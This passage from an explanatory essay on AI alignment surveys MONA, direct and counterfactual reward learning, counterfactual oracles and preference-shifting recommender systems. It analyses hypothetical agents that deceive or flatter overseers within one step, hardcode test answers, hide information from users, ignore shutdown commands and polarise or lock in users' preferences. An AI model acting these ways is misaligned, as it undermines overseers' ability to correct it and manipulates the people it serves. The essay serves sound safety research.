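The experiments don't measure how much good strategy MONA would sacrifice, because the researchers designed each task so that cheating was the way to earn extra reward. A commenter on the post asked for tests on tasks chosen without regard to cheating. One of the authors agreed that such tests would be valuable and said the team had struggled to get multi-step training of any kind to work on language models in more realistic settings.

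Another commenter asked why companies weren't already using such a simple method if it worked. The reply was that it usually lowers measured reward, and that serious reward hacking was still rare. The paper therefore advises against using MONA on early-2025 systems, except where developers can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitors to catch them all.

A third objection was that the overseer could choose the actions itself. The authors answered that performance on the true objective rose during training in both language-model settings. If the overseer is a copy of the untrained agent, that rise means the agent found better actions than the overseer would have chosen. The answer is weaker for the coding task, as they admitted, because they had told the agent, but not the grader, to program badly.

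### How the overseer makes the forecast

For the method to work, the overseer must judge a step by how promising it looks and not by what it later achieves. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| What the overseer does | What the agent can gain from |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally and asks if the step would help | steps that fit the overseer's own plan |
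| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | steps whose use the overseer can see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | also tricks that the predictor expects to succeed |
| Finishes the task personally, perhaps in a simulator, and checks the reward | also steps that nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | also tricks that the agent completes itself, if they work in the simulator |
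| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | everything that ordinary training rewards |

Extra accuracy can make an overseer less safe, for example when it comes from a prediction market. Traders in the loan office might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score, and bid up the price without telling anyone why. The overseer would then approve the summary because of a trick they knew nothing about. The frozen agent that followed the tone of the summaries failed in a similar way, because the learner could influence it.

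The forecasts in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already knew the right behaviour, and no real overseer can provide such a policy. Heath replaced them with simple classifiers that estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour or to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most configurations only once. Heath points out that an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat at it. The result therefore doesn't show whether learned forecasts are safe.

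### Persuasion within a single step

MONA's guarantee follows from the path rule. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent choosing an action has an instrumental control incentive over the state and rewards of that step, but not over those of later steps. If an agent tries to win someone's trust over twenty conversations and benefits only in the last, it therefore gets no reward for the first nineteen.

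But the rewards of the present step include the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues state that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate that approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. They also say that MONA can't fix sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they already believe, since a single reply is enough to win approval. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA as a way to address deception by AI agents. That description is too broad, because MONA doesn't remove the incentive for deception that is rewarded within one step.

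One change to the insurance example shows this. Suppose the attack on the website is so convincing that the user rates it 8 on first reading instead of 5. MONA then reinforces it over the plain answer, which earns 6. The second message reaches a user who no longer checks the website, so the careless recommendation earns 9 and MONA reinforces that too. The agent carries out the whole scheme without ever getting credit for a later rating. Flattery can work the same way if each compliment pleases the user at once and leaves them a little less critical.

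Late ratings weaken the protection here as they do for decoupled approval. A user who dislikes the attack at first, but rates both messages only after coming to agree with the assistant, may give the attack an 8 too. In the discussion, one author recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, to avoid obvious mistakes. This is sensible for a click on a web page, but the immediate result of a message to the overseer includes its effect on the overseer's judgement.

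Designers can make the steps smaller, and Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided that no single step could do unacceptable harm. They expect hacks within a step to be easier to detect than long plans. In the coding task, for instance, the agent sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, which anyone reading the code could see. In a conversation, the natural step is one message, which is long enough for a persuasive argument. A false but convincing explanation is harder to spot than a list of test answers because it gives the reader no reason to look further.

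One commenter worried that the agent would learn to please its judges without doing anything useful. An author replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the wrong link, but would then see the result and approve going back, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. This correction depends on the overseer noticing the mistake, and a successful deception prevents that. Another reply proposed having AI debaters point out flaws in each step to a human rater, who would mark down any step they couldn't follow. The rationale was that an agent can more easily fool a person about the result of weeks of work than about one step. That seems likely, but the experiments had no human raters, so they don't test it.

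Farquhar and colleagues don't guarantee that MONA prevents even long plans. Each step towards a disastrous outcome might look best to the overseer at the time. An agent might also have goals other than its reward, a concern they trace largely to Richard Ngo's essay *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. Such an agent could reason about its own situation and take one step that commits its later selves to those goals. MONA wouldn't reward the agent for this plan, and would penalise it only if the overseer disapproved of the step.

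## Learning from what an uninfluenced person would have said

A MONA agent still gains when it deceives its overseer into giving it a high rating. Two older proposals try to remove this incentive. In *direct learning*, the agent treats ratings as evidence about a preference it can't observe, and gains only by satisfying that preference. With a *counterfactual reward function*, the agent pursues what the person would have taught it if it had followed a safe default policy from the start. Both try to solve what Demski calls the hard problem of wireheading, since they aim at what a person wants rather than what the agent can get the person to say.

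### Ratings as evidence

In direct learning, the reward at time $t$ is $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_*$ is the user's real preferences, which never change and which the agent never sees. The user's ratings, $D_t$, don't appear in the formula, and the agent uses them only to infer $\Theta_*$. The best-known version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. In CIRL, a human and an agent share one reward function, but only the human knows it.

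On the causal influence diagram that Everitt and colleagues draw for direct learning, arrows run from $\Theta_*$ to every rating and every reward. The agent's action also affects the next rating, because it affects what the user sees. The rating then affects the reward only through what the agent does next:

action → rating → next action → state → reward

This is a directed path, so the path rule allows an incentive to influence the rating. But the agent has the same options after one star as after five, so the rating is useful to it only as information. The agent therefore gains by influencing the rating only if that makes the rating more informative about $\Theta_*$.

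In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a standard agent preferred the fool, who always says that both objects are worth 1, to the expert. A direct learner that accounts for the fool's habit gets no information from that answer, so it goes to the expert.

In general, a Bayesian agent's beliefs satisfy

$$\sum_d P(d \mid \pi)\, P(\Theta_* \mid d, \pi) = P(\Theta_*)$$

for every policy $\pi$ that it might follow. Its average belief after hearing from the user equals its belief before, so it can't plan to become convinced of something convenient. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, imagine a robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils and asks its supervisor a leading question to which the answer will almost certainly be "paper clips". A naive learner counts the answer as evidence. A better one ignores it, because the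 supervisor would have said the same thing whatever they wanted.

The argument works only if ratings have no direct effect on the world and carry information only about the user's preferences. CIRL doesn't meet the first condition. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) points out that the human's actions in CIRL also change the state of the world. If a user shows a preference for a clean kitchen by cleaning it, a CIRL agent has a reason to get the user to clean, regardless of what it would learn.

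A programmer can also easily build a direct learner wrongly, by having the agent form a best guess of $\Theta_*$ from the ratings so far and score its plans by that guess. Everitt and colleagues warn that this produces a TI-unaware agent, which doesn't plan for what it will learn. A correctly built direct learner scores each imagined future using everything it would know about $\Theta_*$ by the end of that future.

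### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define the property that a learning process needs if the agent is to have no hold over its result. They describe any such process as a rule $\rho$ that gives the probability of each reward function $R$ once the agent's history $h$ of actions and observations is complete. The process is *uninfluenceable* if some fixed rule $\eta$ assigns reward functions to possible worlds $\mu$ in such a way that, for every $R$ and $h$,

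$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi),$$

where $\xi$ is the agent's prior belief about which world it is in. In other words, the world has already settled which reward function is right, and the agent's history only helps it find out which world that is.

A learning process is *unriggable* if the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent might learn doesn't depend on its policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenced.

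Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking brings a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and medicine brings only 1 if medicine is. The same rule for learning falls into a different class depending on what the child believes about the parents:

| What the child believes | What asking does | Class |
|---|---|---|
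| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | reveals what both parents think | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | gives even odds of each career, whichever parent the child asks | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | lets the child pick the career by picking the parent | riggable |

The middle case is influenceable because what the child learns depends on which parent it asks. In the world where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, a child who asks the mother will learn that banking is right, and a child who asks the father will learn that medicine is. No fixed rule can assign both careers to the same world, so the world alone doesn't determine what the child learns.

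Influence of this kind can do harm even when it leaves the averages unchanged. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because it is then rewarded for losing, which is easy to do on purpose.

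Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, given a large enough set of possible worlds, every unriggable process leads to the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable one. This includes the chess player, whose behaviour can be described as honest learning in a world where the coin lands differently depending on whether the agent chose the swap. Being uninfluenceable therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward function is the one the designers meant.

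Riggable processes behave worse. Suppose the child loses a point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. A child who knows in advance what each parent will say still asks her, because that brings a total of 9 and asking the father brings only 1. Yet under either career's reward function taken alone, asking the mother is the worse choice.

### The envelope

Armstrong and colleagues use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent could then write the reward function itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward function the person *would have written had nobody switched the agent on*, it could still write a note, but the note would not be evidence about its goal.

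In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the designer picks a default policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, and the agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{k} R(S_k; \tilde\Theta_k).$$

The agent's real actions lead to the states $S_k$. The parameters $\tilde\Theta_k$ describe the reward function that the user would have taught the agent by step $k$ if the agent had followed $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ from the start.

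The diagram for this agent has two halves. One contains the agent's real actions, the resulting states, and the reward function the user actually teaches it. The other contains the states and reward function that would have come about under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. The user's underlying preferences influence both halves. Each reward has one arrow from a real state and one from a counterfactual reward function, and no arrow runs from the agent's real actions into the counterfactual half. What the user actually teaches the agent can therefore affect the reward only through the agent's next action. As in direct learning, the agent can benefit from this teaching only as information, in this case about what the user would have said under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$.

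Suppose the assistant that could hook its user on addictive games has a default policy of answering questions and recommending nothing. It scores a plan to promote the games by the standards of a user who never got hooked. The real user may rate the games highly a month later, but that rating doesn't affect the score. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, this is a policy baseline for everything the person teaches.

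The default policy doesn't have to be a good way to do the job. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It earns a point for serving a customer with a wristband. It loses a point for asking to see identification, and another if a human, who checks 1% of customers, finds that it made a mistake. The robot gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. Armstrong and O'Rourke then change the reward for serving so that it depends on whether the customer *would have had* a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. Only adults would have, so the robot now gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. It does this without checking anyone's identification, even though its default policy is to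 check everyone's.

Armstrong and colleagues tested a counterfactual learner on a small grid with a mother, a father, some money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. Each step costs 0.1. The default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so the career she names counts as the right one. The "true score" below is what each agent earns by that standard:

| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner | True score | Counterfactual learner | True score |
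|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | goes straight to the money | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Each random | asks the father, who is closer, and obeys | 2.45 | asks the mother and obeys | 5.0 |

In the middle row, the ordinary learner knows what it would hear, but until someone tells it, its reward function remains an even mixture of the two careers, and the money is worth 5 to it. The experiment shows that the construction works as the theory predicts when the agent knows exactly what each parent might say. The parents on the grid are squares with fixed answers, so they could not change under pressure.

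### Answers that nobody reads

A *counterfactual oracle* avoids the difficulty of imagining an uninfluenced person by occasionally arranging for nobody to be influenced. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, but its answers can still affect the world. In Everitt, Kumar and colleagues' example, a trusted oracle predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, and the prediction bankrupts the company. An oracle rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to make such self-fulfilling predictions.

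Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, have a mechanism hide the oracle's answer on rare, random occasions called *erasures*. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the answer. On all other occasions, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. If $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ the answer, and $I_E$ equals 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward can be

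$$-I_E\,(F - o)^2.$$

The oracle's best answer is the expected value of $F$ given an erasure. When an erasure occurs, nobody has read the answer, so the oracle can't raise its score by changing what people do.

In one experiment, a small neural network learned to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, because the real profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the oracle published a forecast of 6. An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts could have announced 10.5, which would have come true. The counterfactual oracle learned to forecast 6. As intended, its error fell to zero when the forecast was erased before anyone saw it, but not when people saw it.

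The method works only for questions that someone can settle after the oracle's answer is erased. For example, an oracle will give a useful answer about whether a treatment works only if people test the treatment even after an erasure. The automatic scorer must also be safe from manipulation. And people must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, or the first will predict a world in which they have read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses to plan.

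These limits rule out much of what a personal assistant does. An oracle could predict how satisfied a user will be next month, as long as the user never sees the prediction. But a user can't rate a summary they haven't read, so an erasure would remove the rating along with the influence.

### Getting information from people

An agent that wants better information about a person may get it in ways the person would hate. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. They consider the incentive to learn desirable in most cases, and it leads a direct learner to walk over to the user instead of avoiding them. But the proofs limit only why the agent wants the information. An uninfluenceable process stops the agent from steering what it learns but doesn't limit how it speeds up the learning.

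*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that have exactly the same goals as their users but must learn what those goals are, when neither has full information. The paper proves that if the user picks whatever looks best at the moment, the assistant may do best by hiding information from the user to learn their preferences.

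Suppose an assistant doesn't know whether its user cares more about price or comfort. A cheap airline has just fitted better seats than its expensive rival. A user who knows about the seats picks the cheap airline whichever they care about more, so the choice doesn't reveal their preference. If the assistant doesn't mention the seats, a user who cares more about comfort picks the expensive airline, which does reveal it. That user has a worse flight this time, but the assistant uses what it learned to book better ones for years.

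Emmons and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the user plays optimally or has a channel for stating preferences. The second remedy is practical because an assistant can usually ask. But they also find that an assistant with nothing to learn may still leave out information to make a choice easier, if the user makes more mistakes when there is more to consider. They call both kinds of hiding interference rather than deception, because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated, though less certain, beliefs. Few real users know that policy, so direct learning protects a person's beliefs only as far as the agent needs them to be accurate.

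### Misreading the person

A direct learner needs to know how likely each rating is for each preference the user might have. It never observes the preferences, so it can't learn these probabilities from data, and the designer has to supply them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest assuming that people pursue what they want roughly rationally. Everitt and colleagues object that this assumption doesn't describe ratings the agent has tampered with.

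An invented calculation shows what can go wrong. An assistant thinks it equally likely that its user does or doesn't value games. Its designers assumed that people who value games rate them highly 90% of the time and other people 10% of the time, so a high rating moves the estimate to 90% and a low one to 10%. But the part of the assistant that predicts the world has found that after a week of heavy promotion, nearly everyone rates the games highly, again 90% of the time. The average estimate after such a week will be

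$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82,$$

compared with 0.5 if the assistant leaves the user alone. It can now push its own estimate upwards, and if games are easy to supply, it gains by doing so. The learning process has become riggable because two parts of the assistant disagree about what a rating means.

If the designers' mistake affected every part of the assistant, it would see no such opportunity. If it promoted the games for some other reason, it would still treat the ratings as sincere.

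Everitt and Hutter propose a test for the case where the two parts disagree. The agent may follow a policy only if its expected final estimate equals its present one, which rules out the week of promotion. The test depends on an accurate prediction of how promotion affects ratings. Every policy can also fail the test, for example when the agent can already predict exactly what the learning part will conclude. They then suggest comparing the expected estimate with the one a default policy would produce.

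With a counterfactual reward function, the designer doesn't have to specify how preferences produce ratings. The agent can learn how people teach it and apply that to the default policy, provided that the process is stable and works the same way in both halves of the diagram. That assumption is reasonable for software that turns ratings into a reward function, but harder to accept for a person who has relied on an assistant for a year, because the agent has no data on how that person would behave if they hadn't.

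### Corrections that don't count

A direct learner ignores feedback that it considers uninformative. This helps when the feedback is wrong, but it is dangerous when the agent mistakenly thinks so. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The command is meant to be evidence that shutting down is best, but an agent with the wrong set of possible reward functions may conclude otherwise. Carey argues for designs that depend on fewer things being correct, such as one small, verified module instead of a whole set of prior beliefs.

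*Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down when it should. Two of them are that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed. The latter is likely to fail when a correction is most valuable, which is when the human has noticed something the agent missed.

With a counterfactual reward function, the agent can ignore a correction even when it has understood it perfectly. Suppose an assistant keeps booking a user on overnight flights, and the user tells it to stop. Under the default policy the assistant would have booked nothing, so the user might never have thought about overnight flights or given that instruction. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may ignore a real update that the user wouldn't have made under the default policy. This is especially likely when the user is correcting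 the agent's own behaviour, because the default policy would often have given them nothing to correct.

Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise say that their method isn't useful when people are meant to have actual control over the agent. Their alternative makes the reward depend on random events that the agent can't influence or tell apart from the human's real decision. For the concert robot, a drink counts only if a human happened to check that customer's identification. The robot doesn't know which customers those are, so it has to treat every customer as if a human had checked.

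### Whose uninfluenced judgement

The default policy also determines what the agent can learn. Everitt and Hutter note that the agent can't ask for a particular piece of information, because the answer wouldn't count unless the default policy would have asked too. They suggest a default that seeks knowledge or acts at random, so that it encounters many situations. Everitt and colleagues want a default that influences the person as little as possible. These aims conflict, because a policy will find out little if it leaves people alone, but constantly questioning them about unfamiliar choices will affect what they think.

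On the grid with the two parents, the default policy determines whose answer prevails when the parents disagree. The designers chose a policy that goes to the mother, so in those cases the counterfactual learner becomes a banker. Had they chosen one that goes to the father, the same learner would have become a doctor, with the same guarantee that it hadn't influenced the result. Armstrong and colleagues say that designers must define such processes rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

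Everitt and colleagues propose combining these designs with current-RF optimization, which scores plans by the reward function in force now. The agent learns in an uninfluenceable way, so it can plan for what it will find out. If it expects the user to want only a million diamonds, it has a reason not to start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. But it plans as if the learning process will never change, just as a TI-unaware agent ignores future changes to its reward function, so it has no reason to resist when the user changes that process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the present reward function, making the agent an ordinary TI-unaware agent.

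This works around the warning about modifiable processes without refuting it. The agent could still gain by getting someone to rewrite the learning process, but it ignores that possibility when it plans. The user gets a way to make a correction take effect. However, the real user has to notice that they need it, and the agent may have accidentally influenced that user, unlike the hypothetical one who lived with the default policy.

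## Protecting people's preferences in recommender systems

Direct learning assumes that a user's real preferences never change, so an agent can discover them but not alter them. This assumption fits recommender systems badly. These programs choose which posts, videos or articles to show each user, and what people read and watch affects their tastes and opinions. A system that earns more from some preferences than from others may therefore have an incentive to change what users prefer.

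*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) names this problem "user tampering". The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises a simulation in which Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, learned to polarise users with its early recommendations. Its later recommendations catered to the polarised users and succeeded more consistently.

### Freezing a model of the user

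*Agent Incentives* proposes a remedy for a system that shows a user a series of posts and earns a reward for each click. Such a system may gain by making its user more emotional, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that this incentive depends on two arrows in the causal diagram, one from the posts to the user's opinions and one from those opinions to the clicks.

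Designers can hardly stop posts from affecting a user's opinions, but they can stop those changed opinions from affecting the system's reward. They train a separate model of the user's original preferences, freeze it, and reward the system for the clicks that this model predicts. Making the user angrier then doesn't increase the reward, because the frozen model still predicts what the user would have clicked on before. The system still earns reward for choosing posts that suit the user. In the terms of path-specific objectives, the frozen model is a fixed baseline for the user's preferences.

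This works only if the model predicts the original user's clicks. Suppose that 30% of users click on an ordinary news item, whatever they have read before. An angry political post gets clicks from 10% of users who see it on its own, but from 60% of users who have spent a week reading similar posts. If half the click records for angry posts come from each group, and the model can't tell the groups apart, it predicts a click rate of 35%. The system will then choose angry posts over news, even though nobody has updated the model since training. *Agent Incentives* anticipates the problem and suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own. That model would predict 10% for the angry post, so the system would choose the news.

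*Discovering Agents* (2022) uses this weakness to criticise the whole method of reading incentives off a diagram. Developers commonly train user models on records of past clicks. If people reacted differently to posts, those records would differ, and so would the model's predictions and the system's choices. The system's behaviour therefore adapts to the way its posts change people, which *Discovering Agents* regards as a mark of goal-directed influence. Yet the diagram for the frozen model is the same whether the model learned from click records or from individually shown posts, and the path rule finds no incentive in either case.

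According to *Discovering Agents*, analysts can trust the path rule only if the mechanisms behind the variables are independent of one another. Here, how people react to posts must not affect how the model predicts clicks. Designers can meet this condition by controlling where the training data comes from, but they can't check it by looking at the diagram. Most of an operating recommender's records come from people it has already influenced.

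### A simulated audience

In their paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues tested this kind of protection on a simulated audience from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The audience had 10 types of user, and the recommenders were small neural networks that chose among 10 types of article. The probability that a user clicked on an article depended on their interest in that type, and each click earned a reward of 1.

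Each recommendation made users who clicked more loyal, so they visited more often, and made all users more interested in the type of article they had just seen. Farquhar and colleagues protected the users' preferences but not their loyalty, reasoning that a service may try to win loyal users by serving them well but shouldn't try to change what they like.

The recommenders learned to predict clicks, and every 10 steps copies of the best performers replaced the worst. This selection created a long-term incentive to make users' tastes more predictable, because a recommender that did so would get more clicks and be copied. Farquhar and colleagues therefore changed the score that decided which recommenders survived. They calculated it as if the users' preferences had followed a baseline, and tried the fixed, policy and state baselines. The default policy was to recommend articles at random, and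 the state baseline assumed that each user's favourite type of article became slightly more popular with them at every step.

Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. The policy baseline did marginally better than the other two. As intended, loyalty changed about as fast as before. The extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time.

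None of the three stopped the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more, because they showed people the same topics more often. An older method, which moves recommenders between separate groups of users, at first slowed the recommenders' learning, so preferences drifted less. Later it made them more accurate, and preferences drifted more.

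Drift under random recommendations follows from how the simulation works, so the experiment doesn't show that real people change in this way, only that removing the incentive wouldn't keep them safe if they did. Farquhar and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which the content that most interests a user, given their present view of the world, also happens to radicalise them. A recommender with a perfect frozen model of the original user would choose that content simply because that user would click on it.

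### A person with more than one point of view

People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, so slower preference drift isn't obviously better. Farquhar and colleagues couldn't score their recommenders by how good users' final preferences were, because they didn't know what a good outcome would be. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's successive preferences a system should serve.

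They extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to a *dynamic-reward MDP*, or DR-MDP, which consists of

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle.$$

As usual, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states of the world and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. The new element is $\Theta$, the set of *cognitive states* the person may be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person rates the system's behaviour, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ describes how an action changes both the world and the person. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which assigns a reward to any action, including one the system takes while the person is in a different cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues call a situation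 *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under the reward function of every cognitive state the person could reach.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either do nothing or show him conspiracy theories. One exposure turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his original outlook if the system then does nothing. His two outlooks rate the system's actions as follows:

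| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning usually adds up clicks as they happen, so each action gets its rating from the person as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this the *real-time reward*. Bob rates the first conspiracy theory at −100 and every later one at 100. Over $H$ steps, influencing him earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$ and leaving him alone earns $10H$:

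| Number of steps | Influence Bob | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |

From the third step on, the system does better by turning Bob into someone he didn't want to become.

Someone might defend this result by saying that Bob really is better off, or that original Bob's objection was too small. If he hates the idea of spending years as a conspiracy theorist, he should rate the first exposure far below −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings, original Bob could lower his further, and so on without end. They also doubt that ratings from different versions of a person share a common scale. In another of their examples, the influenced version rates everything higher than the original does, giving inaction 25 and influence 20. Adding up real-time ratings then favours influence, even though both versions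 want the system to do nothing.

### Locked in or pushed away

A frozen preference model avoids this by scoring everything with the person's initial ratings, which Carroll and colleagues call the *initial reward*. If Bob has not seen any conspiracy theories when he gives those ratings, the system will not steer him towards them. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers train the model, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he returned to his original outlook and wanted them to stop, the system would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Retraining the model from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept a person's outlook the same, they will express the same preferences again.

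A system can also lock in people's preferences by keeping them from trying things. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a player at first enjoys only delivering finished plates, but comes to enjoy handling onions by doing it. The player might pick up an onion to help the team's score, and then want to spend more time on onions and less on plates. A robot that evaluates the game by the player's initial tastes therefore has a reason to block the player's way to the onions.

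The robot has an instrumental incentive to prevent changes in the player's tastes, even though its scoring standard never changes, because those tastes affect what the player does next, and the player's actions affect the score. Freezing the preferences used to score the outcome doesn't block that path. A full path-specific objective would, because the robot would also predict the player's behaviour from the baseline preferences and so expect no change to prevent.

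Even a full path-specific objective can fail a person like Derek, in an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life. The best plan according to his initial preferences is to get him writing and keep him at it. Living as a poet then changes his preferences, and he rates each further step at −10. The assistant has pushed Derek away from the preferences it was serving and gets no signal that anything is wrong.

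Whether the assistant has an incentive to change Derek's preferences depends on the definition. It has an instrumental control incentive only if the change helps it reach its goal, which it doesn't here, since only the poetry counts. Under Carroll and colleagues' broader definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's cognitive state develop differently from how it would if the system did nothing. They include side effects because many real settings seem to be unstable, and they cite the drift in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation as an example. Their definition is more useful for judging what will happen to Derek, but the narrower one helps a designer identify the cases where the system would look for new ways to change him.

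### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose ratings count. The table gives the optimal behaviour under each, if Bob starts with his original outlook and Derek with his ambition:

| Objective | What scores each action | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person at that moment | converts him | leaves him alone | rewards making people easier to please |
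| Final reward | the person at the end | converts him | pushes him into poetry | ignores every earlier view |
| Initial reward | the person at the start | leaves him alone | pushes him into poetry | locks people in |
| Natural shifts reward | the person as they would have become without the system | leaves him alone | pushes him into poetry | can't value improvement beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | the person at that moment, with a ban on altering how they develop | leaves him alone | leaves him alone | often permits only inaction |
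| Myopic reward | the person at that moment, one step at a time | leaves him alone | pushes him into poetry | misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | one outlook that the designer picks | depends on the pick | depends on the pick | needs the right pick |
| ParetoUD | every outlook the person could reach | leaves him alone | leaves him alone | often permits only inaction |

Natural shifts reward is close to a policy baseline whose default is to do nothing. It fails in Derek's case because, without the assistant, he would have kept dreaming of poetry, so it still scores the plan by that ambition.

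The last objective is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to allow good influence. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable*, the UD in the name, if every reachable cognitive state rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward according to $\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any cognitive state without making it worse for another.

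This rule can permit a lot. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor the cook would prefer cooking and Taylor the teacher would prefer teaching, but both of them, and Taylor today, agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career. But the original Bob vetoes every conspiracy theory, and once he has been influenced, the same rule would let him veto any attempt to help him out of his beliefs.

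Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful in many settings. Their evidence consists of small invented cases with numbers they chose. These cases prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. They also assume that the designer knows every outlook a person might reach and what would lead them there, whereas a real designer would have to learn this and decide what counts as doing nothing. That decision is difficult for a recommender because it always has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive choice and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

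### Short and long horizons

The myopic objective in the table relies on short-sighted training, as MONA does. Bob's case shows why this can help. Converting him yields 110 less reward than leaving him alone at the first step and 90 more at each later step, so a system that looks only one or two steps ahead won't do it. Some kinds of influence also take many steps to carry out, and a system trained on episodes shorter than that can't learn them.

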